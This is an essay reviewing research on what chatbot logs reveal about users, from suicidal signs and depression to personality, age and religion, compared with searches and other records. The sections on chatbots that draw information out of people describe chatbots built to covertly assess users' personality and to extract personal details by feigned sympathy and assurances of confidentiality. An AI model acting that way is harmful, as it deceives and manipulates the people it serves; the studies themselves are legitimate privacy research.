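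OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, and Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) calculates that 0.15% of them is more than a million people. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.05% is nearly nine million messages a week. heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the announcement, mistakenly gave the 0.15% as a share of conversations rather than users.

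OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures a lot. If its software wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the other users, those errors alone would account for 0.1 percentage points, two thirds of the published figure. By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the 2025 rate, about 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the rate may have changed. People also type such things into search engines, so we can't tell from these figures whether chatbots receive more of them.

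None of the samples is ideal. Zaman and Garimella's donors were crowdworkers paid for their chat histories, and people with damaging secrets were probably less willing to take part. Mental state accounted for 16.9% of Brazilians' disclosures, against 5 to 10% in the other countries, so the average may not apply to Britain or Japan. WildChat probably over-represents sensitive requests. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some people used it to hide requests that might have got them banned from ChatGPT, such as erotic stories. OpenAI's sample is the most representative of ChatGPT users, but outsiders can't check how its software sorted the messages.

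### Three chatbots and fifteen messages

Audits can't show whether chatbots cause any of this disclosure, because people who like to confide may have moved from diaries and forums to ChatGPT. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to chatbots that behave differently.

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot, without knowing what the study was about, and then fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire. One version of the chatbot was told to work out the person's Big Five traits without revealing that it was doing so, another was told to get to know them as if they had just met, and the third was an ordinary helpful assistant. Afterwards, GPT-4 read each transcript and scored the person's traits.

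Scores from the chatbot that was secretly assessing people correlated with the questionnaire at 0.443 on average, compared with 0.218 for the chatbot that was getting to know them and 0.117 for the assistant. They accounted for about 20%, 5% and 1% of the differences between people. Gladstone and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 using a year of spending records. So a short chat with an inquisitive chatbot revealed more about personality than a year of purchases, but a short chat with an ordinary assistant did not, and may have revealed less. The two studies used different people and questionnaires, but the gap between the inquisitive chatbot and purchases is too large for that to be the likely explanation.

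Peters and colleagues also told half the participants to have a natural conversation, as with a person they had just met, and the other half to use the chatbot however they liked. These instructions made no significant difference. The chatbot's behavior mattered much more than its users' aims, which is fairly good evidence that chatbots can draw information out of people.

Participants didn't seem to mind. They rated the assessing chatbot about as natural, pleasant and engaging as the one that was getting to know them, and rated both as more natural and humanlike than the assistant. Someone using such a chatbot would probably not notice the assessment.

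The individual results are imprecise because each of the six groups had fewer than 100 people. Nine of the ten correlations for the assistant were too uncertain to rule out zero. The assistant's average is also probably lower than it would be in real use. Its users had no problem of their own to solve, they sent 15 messages instead of several hundred, and GPT-4 is far behind the models of December 2026. The study also measured how well a model could judge lasting traits, which only indirectly shows how much people disclosed.

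### Asking openly and asking kindly

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, counted the disclosures themselves. They randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that ran on three small or medium-sized open models. Some of the chatbots had no special instructions. The others tried to collect personal details in one of three ways:

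- The direct chatbots openly asked for details at every turn.
- The helpful chatbots first answered the user's question and then asked.
- The sympathetic chatbots did the same, but also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users of confidentiality.

A program then counted the details each person gave, from a list of 103 kinds.

People told the ordinary chatbots very little personal information, and in about 85% of conversations those chatbots rarely asked for any. Chatbots using any of the three strategies for collecting it got significantly more. The direct and helpful chatbots got the most, in similar amounts, and the sympathetic ones got less than those but more than the ordinary ones. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health conditions.

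Zhan and colleagues nevertheless call the sympathetic approach the most effective, because people trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and saw less risk in it than in the other two strategies for collecting personal information. They were also more honest with it. The researchers identified 40 participants who had given false details, mostly by checking their answers against the recruitment company's records. Thirty-three of them had talked to a direct or helpful chatbot, four to a sympathetic one and three to an ordinary one. Counting disclosures therefore exaggerates how much accurate information the direct and helpful chatbots collected, though we don't know by how much.

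For comparison, the experiment also used a web form to request personal details before the conversation, in return for a more personal experience. Only 24% of people gave any on the form, while more than 90% of those who talked to a chatbot designed to collect them did. The form was easy to skip, whereas ignoring a question in the middle of a conversation feels rude, even when the question comes from a program. This difference makes it harder to tell whether people trust chatbots more than forms, but it may also be a large part of why people disclose things to chatbots.

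Most people use chatbots that weren't designed to collect personal information, and the ordinary chatbots in both experiments drew out little of it. But commercial chatbots may ask more questions than those did, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI has published example replies to people in distress, and two of them end by inviting the person to say more. In one, the chatbot asks a frightened user which part feels most frightening. A counsellor would ask the same thing, since it is hard to help somebody without knowing what is wrong, but the user's answer to the chatbot also becomes part of the log.

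### Is it easier to tell a machine?

People often say they confide in machines because machines don't judge them. Long before ChatGPT, Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler pooled 39 studies in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (1996) and found that people disclosed more when they answered questions on a computer. The effect was larger in comparisons with face-to-face interviews and for sensitive questions, but smaller in the more recent of the 39 studies.

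Lucas, Gratch and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *It's Only a Computer* (2014). Participants had a health interview with an animated character. Some believed a computer controlled it, and others believed a person did. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid of disclosing things and tried less hard to make a good impression. They also showed more sadness, and observers judged them more willing to disclose.

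Other studies have not found that people disclose more to chatbots. For *The Media Inequality* (2017), Yi Mou and Kun Xu had 245 people read transcripts of six users chatting with Microsoft's chatbot Little Ice and with human friends. The readers judged that the users were more open and disclosed more with their friends. In a 2024 experiment cited by Mireshghallah and colleagues, people disclosed about as much to a chatbot as to another person. They felt more anonymous and less judged with the chatbot, but they trusted the person more.

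These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they compare chatbots with different kinds of people. People have less reason to trust a stranger conducting a health interview, who might judge them, than a friend. Little Ice was also much worse at conversation than today's chatbots. So the chatbot's advantage should be greatest for things that people can't easily tell their friends. Carla has told nobody she knows, perhaps because word might reach her husband, and a chatbot looks safer.

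Even if people disclose more to machines than to other people, they may not disclose more to chatbots than to search engines. People type embarrassing questions into search engines because nobody is judging them there either. So if conversations do contain more disclosures than searches, the lack of judgement can't be the main reason.

### Why extra detail pays

A better explanation is that adding detail improves a chatbot's answer but often doesn't improve search results, because a traditional search engine only finds pages that already exist. Carla can search for "what to do before leaving husband" and get some decent checklists. If she adds that she is 43, that her son has exams until June and that she has £3,000, the results are unlikely to improve, because nobody has written a page for that combination. They might even get worse and include pages about exam stress. People who search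 a lot learn to leave such details out.

A chatbot tailors its answer to the person asking. With the same details, it can advise Carla on whether £3,000 would cover a deposit and on what to tell her son before his exams. Each fact she adds makes the answer more useful to her, so she has a reason to disclose things even if the chatbot never asks and she feels no warmth towards it. The most common kind of health disclosure that Zaman and Hoque found fits this explanation. People who gave their age, sex or job along with a health question mostly wanted an answer that applied to them, rather than to confess something.

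People also disclose more to chatbots because they can reply to what the chatbot says. If a chatbot suggests that Carla stay with a relative, she may reply that her husband would look for her at her sister's first, whereas she could just close a web page that suggested the same thing. She didn't plan to disclose this and the chatbot didn't ask; she was correcting a bad suggestion. Search logs contain few disclosures of this kind because search engines have traditionally treated each query separately.

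None of these experiments gave people with the same real problem either a search engine or a chatbot and compared what they typed, so the explanation is only plausible. If it is right, people should begin to put their circumstances into the search box too as search engines start to give conversational answers and better results for longer questions.

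## Which record predicts more about the same person?

The figures for Likes, spending, searches and chats mostly come from different people, and researchers analysed them with different programs. If chats score higher than spending records, the chats may be more revealing, or the program used to analyse them may have been better. A fairer comparison uses one program to analyse several records from the same people. Zaman and Garimella did this with chats, searches and viewing histories.

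### Four records from 212 people

Of the crowdworkers who donated their ChatGPT histories, 212 in India also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube watch histories. They answered survey questions about their age, gender, religion, education, monthly household income and vote in the 2024 general election. The survey also covered caste, but the researchers left it out of the experiment because they didn't want to legitimise automated caste profiling.

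Llama 3.3 then read each record separately and guessed the six facts, choosing from short lists such as four age brackets or three levels of education. The instructions differed only in the name of the data source. Unlike the programs that predicted traits from Likes or spending, Llama had no examples with known answers to learn from. It relied on its general training, which includes a good deal about patterns such as who searches for bridal wear.

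The table shows the weighted F1 score for each record, where 1 is perfect. The last column, calculated from the published group sizes, is the score for always guessing the most common answer.

| Fact | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing | Always the commonest answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
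| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 | Group sizes not published |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | Group sizes not published |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | Group sizes not published |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 | Group sizes not published |

ChatGPT histories best predicted age, education and voting preference. Google searches best predicted gender and income, and YouTube searches best predicted religion. Viewing histories were the worst predictor of everything except religion, partly because other people in the household watch videos on the same account.

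Zaman and Garimella conclude that searches are better for "transactional" facts and chats for facts embedded in a narrative. But religion isn't obviously transactional. A simpler explanation is that people use each service for different things. They go to YouTube to hear a prayer and to ChatGPT for help with coursework, and asking for that help reveals something about their education and probably their age.

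### How much of this is guesswork?

The scores for gender look high, but 174 of the 212 donors were men. A program that always answered "man" would be right 82% of the time and score 0.74. Working back from the published rates gives a clearer picture:

| Record | Women correctly identified, out of 38 | Men mistaken for women, out of 174 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google searches | 23 | 5 |
| YouTube searches | 22 | 5 |
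| ChatGPT | 20 | 5 |
| YouTube viewing | 18 | 7 |

The lead of Google searches over ChatGPT on gender therefore comes down to three women.

We can't calculate what guessing would have scored for religion, but it may be high. About 80% of Indians are Hindu. If the same was true of the donors, always answering "Hindu" would have scored 0.71, the same as Llama scored from the chats. Education has a similar problem, since many of these crowdworkers may have been graduates. The results for age are the most convincing, because predictions from all four records were far better than guessing.

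The researchers give no margins of error either. As a rough guide, suppose that for a third of the 212 donors, one record leads to the right answer and another to the wrong one. Two equally good records could then differ by up to about 0.08 by chance. By that standard, ChatGPT and Google searches clearly differ only on age. YouTube searches are clearly better than ChatGPT for religion, clearly worse for education and narrowly worse for voting preference. So chats were probably about as revealing as searches overall, and the division into three facts each might not hold in a larger study.

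### What the filter removed

Before giving the chats to Llama, Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnic background. This suited their main purpose of testing whether anonymised chat logs are safe to share. But it puts the chats at a disadvantage in a comparison with searches, because such statements are what we would most expect to find in chats but not in other records.

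The researchers describe no such filter for the other three records, which still contained their most direct clues, such as YouTube searches for "namaz ka tarika" (how to perform the Muslim prayer).

Search records predicted gender and religion better than chats did, while chats were better for education and voting preference. The filter targeted only the first two of these traits, so this is the pattern we would expect if it had made the chats less predictive. Age and income don't fit the pattern, though. Chats were best for age even though the filter targeted it, and Google searches were best for income even though the filter did not target it.

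The filter may also have removed more messages than it was instructed to. The paper uses the label "UNSAFE" both for the removed messages and for all messages containing any personal information. If these are the same messages, Llama read chat histories with about a third of the messages missing, and the chats' scores for education and income are probably too low as well.

Either way, the comparison is between filtered chats and unfiltered searches. If Carla's husband picked up her unlocked phone, he would see her unfiltered chats and probably learn more than these scores suggest. We don't know how much more, because Zaman and Garimella did not test unfiltered chats.

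### Can one record be better for every purpose?

ChatGPT has the highest average across the six scores, at 0.67, just ahead of Google searches at 0.65. This ranking depends on which facts the survey covered, and few observers care equally about all six. For example, someone looking for members of a religious minority doesn't need an accurate guess of their age.

The statistician David Blackwell proposed a stricter test in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). One source of information is more informative than another only if it is at least as useful for every decision, whatever the decision-maker's goal. Blackwell's theorem shows that this holds exactly when we could produce the weaker source from the stronger one by blurring it or adding random noise. For example, a file that gives Carla's location to the nearest metre is more informative than one that gives only the nearest town, because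 anyone with the first file can work out what is in the second.

*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that, for questions with two possible answers, the test only requires comparing the two kinds of error. For gender, the test ranks Google searches above ChatGPT conversations. Llama identified more women from the searches than from the conversations and mistook no more men for women, so its guesses from searches were at least as useful whichever mistake matters more. The ranking still depends on those three women.

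No record is the best predictor of all six facts. ChatGPT histories predict education better than YouTube searches do, but they predict religion less well. The table is less clear about ChatGPT histories and Google searches, because where Google searches do better, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Unfiltered chats might predict all six facts at least as well as Google searches do.

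Blackwell's test is so demanding that we shouldn't conclude much from a failure. A record fails if it lacks one useful fact that the other contains. Carla's chats could include her plans, her fears and her savings and still fail against her location record if she never mentioned where she was on Thursday afternoon. The test also assumes that the observer makes perfect use of the information, whereas the table shows only what Llama 3.3 could extract from it.

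Somebody who already has Carla's searches mainly needs to know how much her chats would add. An ideal observer would do at least as well with both records as with one, since they could ignore the other. But Llama never read all four records together in the experiment, so the results can't show whether the chats would have added a lot or almost nothing.

### The record or its reader?

Eighteen of the Indian donors were 45 or older, and Llama put none of them in that age bracket, whichever record it used. Their chats, searches and viewing histories are unlikely to have all lacked signs of middle age, so Llama was probably biased against choosing the oldest bracket. Its errors in the larger sample, 1,057 people in four countries whose filtered chats it also read, suggest the same bias.

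| Group | People | Share correctly identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% |
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |

Zaman and Garimella analysed 600 of the short explanations Llama wrote before its guesses and found four recurring assumptions: that people who discuss technical subjects are men, that technical skill suggests a Westerner, that fluent English suggests an American, and that modern interests suggest a young person. A model's explanation isn't always the real reason for its answer, but Llama's errors here match these assumptions. It mistook 165 women for men and 56 men for women. When it named a country outside the four, it chose the United States or Britain 113 times out of 124.

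These assumptions also help explain why Llama needed so little of most histories to settle on the right gender. A model that answers "man" unless the history suggests otherwise will be right about most men immediately. Llama needed a median of 5% of the history for men and 20% for women. After reading 5% of each history, it was correct for 73% of people, while always answering "man" would have been correct for 66%.

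A different model might have made fewer mistakes with the same chats. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested four openly available models on samples of 100 guesses for each fact. The weakest model was right about gender 62% of the time and age 38% of the time, while Llama 3.3 was right 76% and 51% of the time. The gaps between these two models were larger than most of the gaps between records in the four-record table.

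*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), by Chen, Tag and colleagues, separates the two effects more clearly. It uses about 435,000 adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers, who had installed a browser plug-in to collect them. The record contained only what Facebook's software chose to show these people, not anything they had typed or bought. Given all of a person's adverts, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly guessed their gender 75% of the time and their age bracket, out of seven, 41% of the time.

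Chen and colleagues compare these results with guesses based on the Australian census. This makes the model look better than it should, because the volunteers were not typical Australians. Always guessing the more common gender in the census would have been right for only 36% of them. Always guessing the other gender would have been right for 64%, and the model's guesses from adverts were about 11 percentage points more accurate than that.

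The researchers also gave the same 100 short browsing sessions, each with 3 to 50 adverts, to six people and six models. Gemini 2.0 Flash got gender right in 60% of sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 76% and the people in 74% on average. All of them were poor at picking the right income band out of twelve. The people were right in 8.5% of sessions and the models in 6% to 14%, while random guessing would be right in about 8%.

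With 100 sessions, any of these figures could be off by nearly ten points, and the people saw pictures while the models read descriptions of them. Still, the adverts clearly contained evidence about gender that the weaker models missed, though they probably contained none about exact income.

The best models in that test date from 2025, and models from December 2026 would probably do better with all four of the Indian donors' records. It is less clear which record would gain most, but I guess it would be searches if the chats were unfiltered, because even a weak model can understand "I'm 43", while working out someone's age from a hundred searches takes more skill. Better models might then narrow the gap between chats and searches, and make it matter less whether a person ever confided in a chatbot.

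### Personality and attachment

None of the six facts in the four-record comparison is about personality. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three groups on each of the Big Five traits. The models beat random guessing in some cases but not all.

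Models predicted personality from chat history with at most 61% accuracy, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, a news report on the research (Desmarais, 2026). They were most accurate for agreeableness and emotional stability and least accurate for conscientiousness, and longer chat histories improved their accuracy.

Accuracy also varied with the topic of conversation. For extraversion, it was 44% above the baseline in conversations about relationships and personal reflection. This is a relative gain, so if the baseline was one in three, the models were right 48% of the time. Such conversations make up only about 2% of messages, by OpenAI's count.

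To compare chats with other writing, we should again use models that are as similar as possible to read both. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on people's Facebook status updates, and the models' guesses correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average. Using GPT-4, Peters and colleagues got a correlation of 0.12 from short chats with an ordinary assistant and 0.44 from short chats with one that was secretly assessing the user. The Facebook result falls between these two, but the studies used different people and different amounts of text.

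Personal subject matter doesn't guarantee good predictions. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used transcripts of interviews in which Americans talked about recent emotional and social experiences. These interviews were more intimate than most chatbot conversations. Three models, including Llama 3.3, guessed the personalities of 518 of the interviewees, and the highest correlation between the guesses and questionnaire scores for any Big Five trait was 0.25. The questionnaire had only two questions per trait, which limits how high the correlation could go, and none of the models was among the strongest available at the time.

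How people write may reveal something that their topics don't. Psychologists define "attachment anxiety" as a tendency to fear abandonment and need reassurance, and "attachment avoidance" as discomfort with closeness. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of Washington measured both in 168 people aged 18 to 25, and counted different kinds of words in the ChatGPT histories of 105 of them. People with more attachment anxiety used more emotional words (a correlation of 0.31) and more words such as "I" and "me" (0.28). Avoidance was not reliably associated with any kind of word.

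A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the differences in anxiety between people, so these word counts would identify anxious individuals poorly. The researchers describe the findings as associations across a group. The findings matter because more anxious people also said they trusted ChatGPT's information more, which could make them easier to mislead.

The researchers suggest that people may reveal their attachment style even when they use ChatGPT for homework. In a sample of 100 messages from highly anxious users, 74 were requests for homework help, technical help or information. But 13 were more personal, including one from somebody who missed an ex and couldn't sleep. The word counts combined all of a person's short messages, so a few such confessions might account for much of the association with attachment style. Counting only the words in homework messages would show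 whether the association holds without them. If it did, chats would have an advantage over searches, since people rarely type "I" or describe their feelings when they search for a train timetable.

### Fifteen facts from one conversation

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, October 2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5.4, but on invented conversations. The researchers took 240 profiles from an American health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a conversation with a supportive chatbot. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and made up to three guesses at each of 21 facts about the person.

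The most revealing of the 240 conversations exposed 15 of the 21 facts within three guesses and 11 on the first guess. The average conversation exposed between eight and nine within three guesses and about seven on the first. Allowing three guesses is too generous for some facts. Distress, for example, had only three possible levels, so anybody who guessed all three would be right.

The study's invented conversations probably exaggerate how much real people reveal about their mental health and understate how much they reveal about their age, sex and education. GPT-5.4 found evidence of how depressed the person was in 86% of the invented conversations, even though the researchers had told Claude to treat personal information as private. It found such evidence in only 27% of the real counselling transcripts that the researchers used for comparison. The person's sex was apparent in 25% of the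 invented conversations and 86% of the real ones.

The result for distress is still the most interesting, because distress is a passing state. The profiles were split equally between low, moderate and serious distress, and GPT-5.4's first guess was right 65% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Claude was given each person's distress level and told to vary its mood to match, so real people may be harder to read.

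The four-record comparison in India covered facts such as age, religion and education, which the older records reveal best. It did not cover passing states such as panic and grief, or intentions such as a plan to leave a husband in June, so it could not have shown whether chats reveal these much better than searches do.

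## Do conversations state what other records only suggest?

Carla's phone recorded forty minutes at an address with a law firm, but an observer has to guess why she went. She told a chatbot that she plans to leave in June, after her son's exams, and that she is afraid of how her husband will react. Because she stated her intention, her reason and her fear herself, an observer only has to believe her. This is the best argument that conversations differ in kind from other records, because it rests on how the evidence works, not on which record scores higher for accuracy.

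### Symptoms and statements

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes two senses of the word "mean". In the first, spots mean measles because they are a symptom of it, so if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. In the second, three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full because conductors use them to tell people so. The rings still mean this if the conductor has miscounted.

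Grice then imagined showing a man either a photograph or a drawing of his wife being too familiar with somebody else. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he came across it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he realised that the person who drew it was trying to inform him and wasn't just doodling. On Grice's account, people mean something in the second sense when they intend to produce a belief or another effect in an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

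Carla's movements and purchases are like the photograph. Her visit to the law firm is evidence regardless of what she intended, and she would prefer that nobody drew conclusions from it. Her message to the chatbot is like the drawing, because she wrote it so that the chatbot would take it as true and advise her accordingly. Philosophers dispute whether a chatbot can recognise an intention, but Grice's definition concerns what the speaker intends, so it may be enough that Carla expects to be understood.

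Search queries are harder to classify. Grice describes getting rid of a greedy visitor by throwing a pound note out of the window. The visitor would run after it whether or not he saw the purpose, so throwing the note didn't mean anything in the second sense. Similarly, somebody who types "divorce lawyer free consultation" gets a list of lawyers whether or not anyone recognises that she wants a divorce. People type most queries to get a page, not to tell anyone something.

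### How many explanations fit?

An observer can't see which explanation of a person's record is right, only how common each explanation is among people with similar records. In an example with invented figures, 100 of 10,000 married people plan to leave their spouses within three months.

| Evidence | People planning to leave, out of 100 | Other people, out of 9,900 | Chance that someone with this evidence plans to leave |
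| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visit to an address with a law firm | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Late-night search for a divorce lawyer | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Message telling a chatbot about the plan | 25 | 5 | 83% |

The 100 other visitors were seeing the dentist upstairs, making a will, buying a house or contesting a parking fine. The 60 other searchers were helping a friend, were worried about their parents' marriage or were angry for an evening. Five people told a chatbot about a plan they didn't have, perhaps because they were writing a story.

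The message is the strongest single piece of evidence, but the visit and the search together could be stronger. If the two were independent within each group, eight of the people planning to leave would have done both, compared with fewer than one of the others, so someone who had done both would be over 90% likely to be planning to leave. The true figure would be lower, because a person helping a divorcing friend might well do both. Still, a few weak clues together can indicate Carla's plans about as well as her own statement can.

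A woman's searches, purchases and location records can't establish timing or reasons in the same way as her message to a chatbot. An observer of those records would first have to think of her son's exams as the explanation, but she gives that explanation in her message.

### Does it matter that she told somebody?

Moran (2005) goes further than Grice in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, arguing that telling people something gives them a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does, because the speaker openly takes responsibility for its truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts this assurance, which has to be deliberate, with a fingerprint in an ice cream shop, which is evidence that someone was there whether or not they meant to leave it.

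If Moran is right, assurance makes conversations different in kind from other records, but it doesn't help anyone who reads another person's log. Carla gave her assurance to the chatbot, if she gave it to anyone, and her husband, a hacker or a company employee who read the log would be eavesdropping. The encyclopedia describes an objection to Moran's view from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which Evelyn overhears your friend telling you that the shop is open. Evelyn knows your friend as well as you do, so it is hard to see how your belief could be better founded than hers. Either the assurance adds nothing, or it adds something that eavesdroppers don't get. In both cases, Carla's message is ordinary evidence for eavesdroppers, though very good evidence.

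An eavesdropper may even hear more of the truth than the people a speaker would normally address. An older edition of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out that speakers with nothing to gain have no motive to lie. Carla has strong reasons to lie to her husband about June and few to lie to a program whose advice she wants, so her log is more useful to him than a conversation with her would be.

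Diaries and letters also state what other records only suggest. A letter is addressed to a particular person, so it fits Moran's account of telling better than a chat does. A diary may have no audience, but Schmitt argues in *The Assurance View of Testimony* that people can assert things without assuring anybody, as when someone alone at home says "I'm alone". Much of what people type to chatbots late at night may be closer to this than to telling. People were writing down their intentions, reasons and fears long before chatbots existed, and others were reading them.

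### Why believe people about their own minds?

We usually accept that a sincere person knows better than anyone else whether she is frightened. Philosophers call this first-person authority, and psychologists rely on it too. The PHQ-8, a standard depression questionnaire, asks people how often in the past two weeks they have felt down, slept badly or taken little pleasure in things. When researchers test whether GPS records or Likes reveal something about a person's mind, they usually check them against the person's own answers on a form. A chatbot log in which someone volunteers the same answers therefore contains something close to the evidence researchers use to check other records.

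People are less reliable about why they feel or act as they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the rightmost pair far more often than the leftmost, but none of them gave position as a reason. Carla may be similarly wrong about why she has been so tired or why she stopped loving her husband.

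She knows her reason for waiting until June, however, because she made the plan and the exams were part of it, not because she observed herself. Moran defends a view like this in an earlier book, *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), where he argues that we have authority about our own intentions because we settle them by making up our minds. If he is right, statements should be particularly good evidence of plans and the reasons for them.

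Conversations help much less with personality traits, since people seldom think to say that they are careless or agreeable. In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), 102 interviewees, nearly all men, described the previous day, a recent challenge and some good and bad experiences. They said plenty about what had happened to them and how they coped, but GPT-4o's guesses at their Big Five traits had correlations of only −0.06 to 0.18 with their scores on a ten-question personality test.

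### Can programs detect depression in people's words?

Many programs that look for distress in text count words as symptoms and ignore what people state. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, used this method on 683 patients from an American emergency department who had shared their Facebook posts and medical records. Of these patients, 114 had a diagnosis of depression in their records. Using only posts from before the diagnosis, or from the same period for the other patients, the program predicted who had been diagnosed with an AUC of 0.69.

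The study also lets us compare what the same people wrote with when they wrote it. The hours and days of their posts gave an AUC of only 0.54, and the posts' length and frequency gave 0.59. Adding these measures to the words barely improved the prediction. This suggests that conversations reveal more than records that contain little besides times, though Facebook posts are themselves a kind of conversation with friends.

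Patients' posts became more revealing as the diagnosis approached. Among the 307 patients with enough posts, the AUC was 0.62 for posts written three to nine months before diagnosis and 0.72 for those from the last six months. A lasting trait would have been about equally visible in both periods, so the program was probably detecting a passing state, at least in part. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness* reports a similar pattern on Facebook, where some differences between patients and healthy volunteers grew as the patients' first psychiatric admission approached.

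Some of this accuracy is possible without analyzing language. In *Head versus heart*, guesses from Facebook language correlated with depression scores at 0.31, while guesses from age and gender alone reached 0.25. Loneliness was harder to predict, with correlations of 0.20 from language and 0.13 from age and gender.

Word counts have so far detected depression less well in chatbot conversations than in Facebook posts, even though people write to chatbots in private. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada donated their ChatGPT conversations and took the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. The best program had an AUC of 0.59 for identifying the 195 people with at least moderate symptoms, hardly better than the 0.57 that Müller and colleagues got from GPS records. It found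 49% of them, and 34% of the people it flagged had such symptoms, compared with about 25% if people had been flagged at random.

I don't think this shows that chats reveal little about depression, because the questionnaire covered two weeks while the histories could cover many months. Most of the messages were also about other things, so any disclosures were mixed in with unrelated text. Mental health was the subject of 5.7% of conversations for people with more symptoms and 3.1% for the rest.

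Sorting the conversations by what people said showed larger differences between the groups. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, labelled 2.0% of the more depressed group's conversations as showing sustained self-blame, worthlessness or hopelessness, and 0.7% of the others'. A strong model that looked for such conversations in the last two weeks of a log and read them carefully would probably score well above 0.59, but Sehgal and colleagues didn't test one.

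### Can programs find the statements?

Models do much better at detecting something people have said. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how a language model had classified them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The model had flagged all six, along with five that contained neither.

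With only six cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 54%. The false alarm rate is better established, at just under 1%, but even that would be a problem in a general chatbot, where the subject comes up less often. If one conversation in 1,000 contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury and the model detected every one, about nine in ten of its flags would still be wrong.

"Six out of six" and Sehgal and colleagues' 49% don't show that suicidal thoughts are easier to detect than depression, because the two studies measured different things. The Ash study measured how well a model finds statements. Its clinicians judged the same text that the model had read, so a suicidal user who talked only about work would have counted as correctly unflagged. Sehgal and colleagues' ChatGPT study measured how well people's words reveal depression, stated or not. They checked their program against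 a questionnaire, so people who were depressed but never mentioned it counted as misses.

Even direct statements can be hard to recognize when they are in code. One Ash user explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for things like suicidal thoughts, black meant thinking about it intensely, and red meant being about to act. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's separate safety classifier missed it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources. Someone who saw only one of the later messages could not have understood it without the earlier explanation. People also often express thoughts of self-harm indirectly and in ways particular to their culture, and *VEILED-SH* (2026) is a set of test messages built around this problem.

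Programs are also much better at detecting distress than at rating its severity. For *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, and a psychiatrist sorted them into four levels of severity. "I wish I wasn't here" would be at a lower level than "I have the pills and picked a night". OpenAI's moderation tool, which companies use to screen messages, separated the two higher levels from the two lower ones with an F1 score of 0.86, but calling every post high-risk would have scored 0.79, because 65% of the posts were in the higher levels. Averaged over the four levels, the tool's F1 score was only 0.40, and it put too many posts in the most severe level. A language model given the psychiatrist's definitions scored 0.56.

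Wang and colleagues found the same unevenness in their invented conversations. GPT-5.4's first guess about whether a person was married was right 93% of the time, but its guess about how often the person got emotional support was right 40% of the time. People say "my husband" in passing but hedge about their feelings. In *Why Are We Lonely?* (2026), GPT-5 was right 76% to 80% of the time on 15 questions about the loneliness of people who had written 60 Reddit posts.

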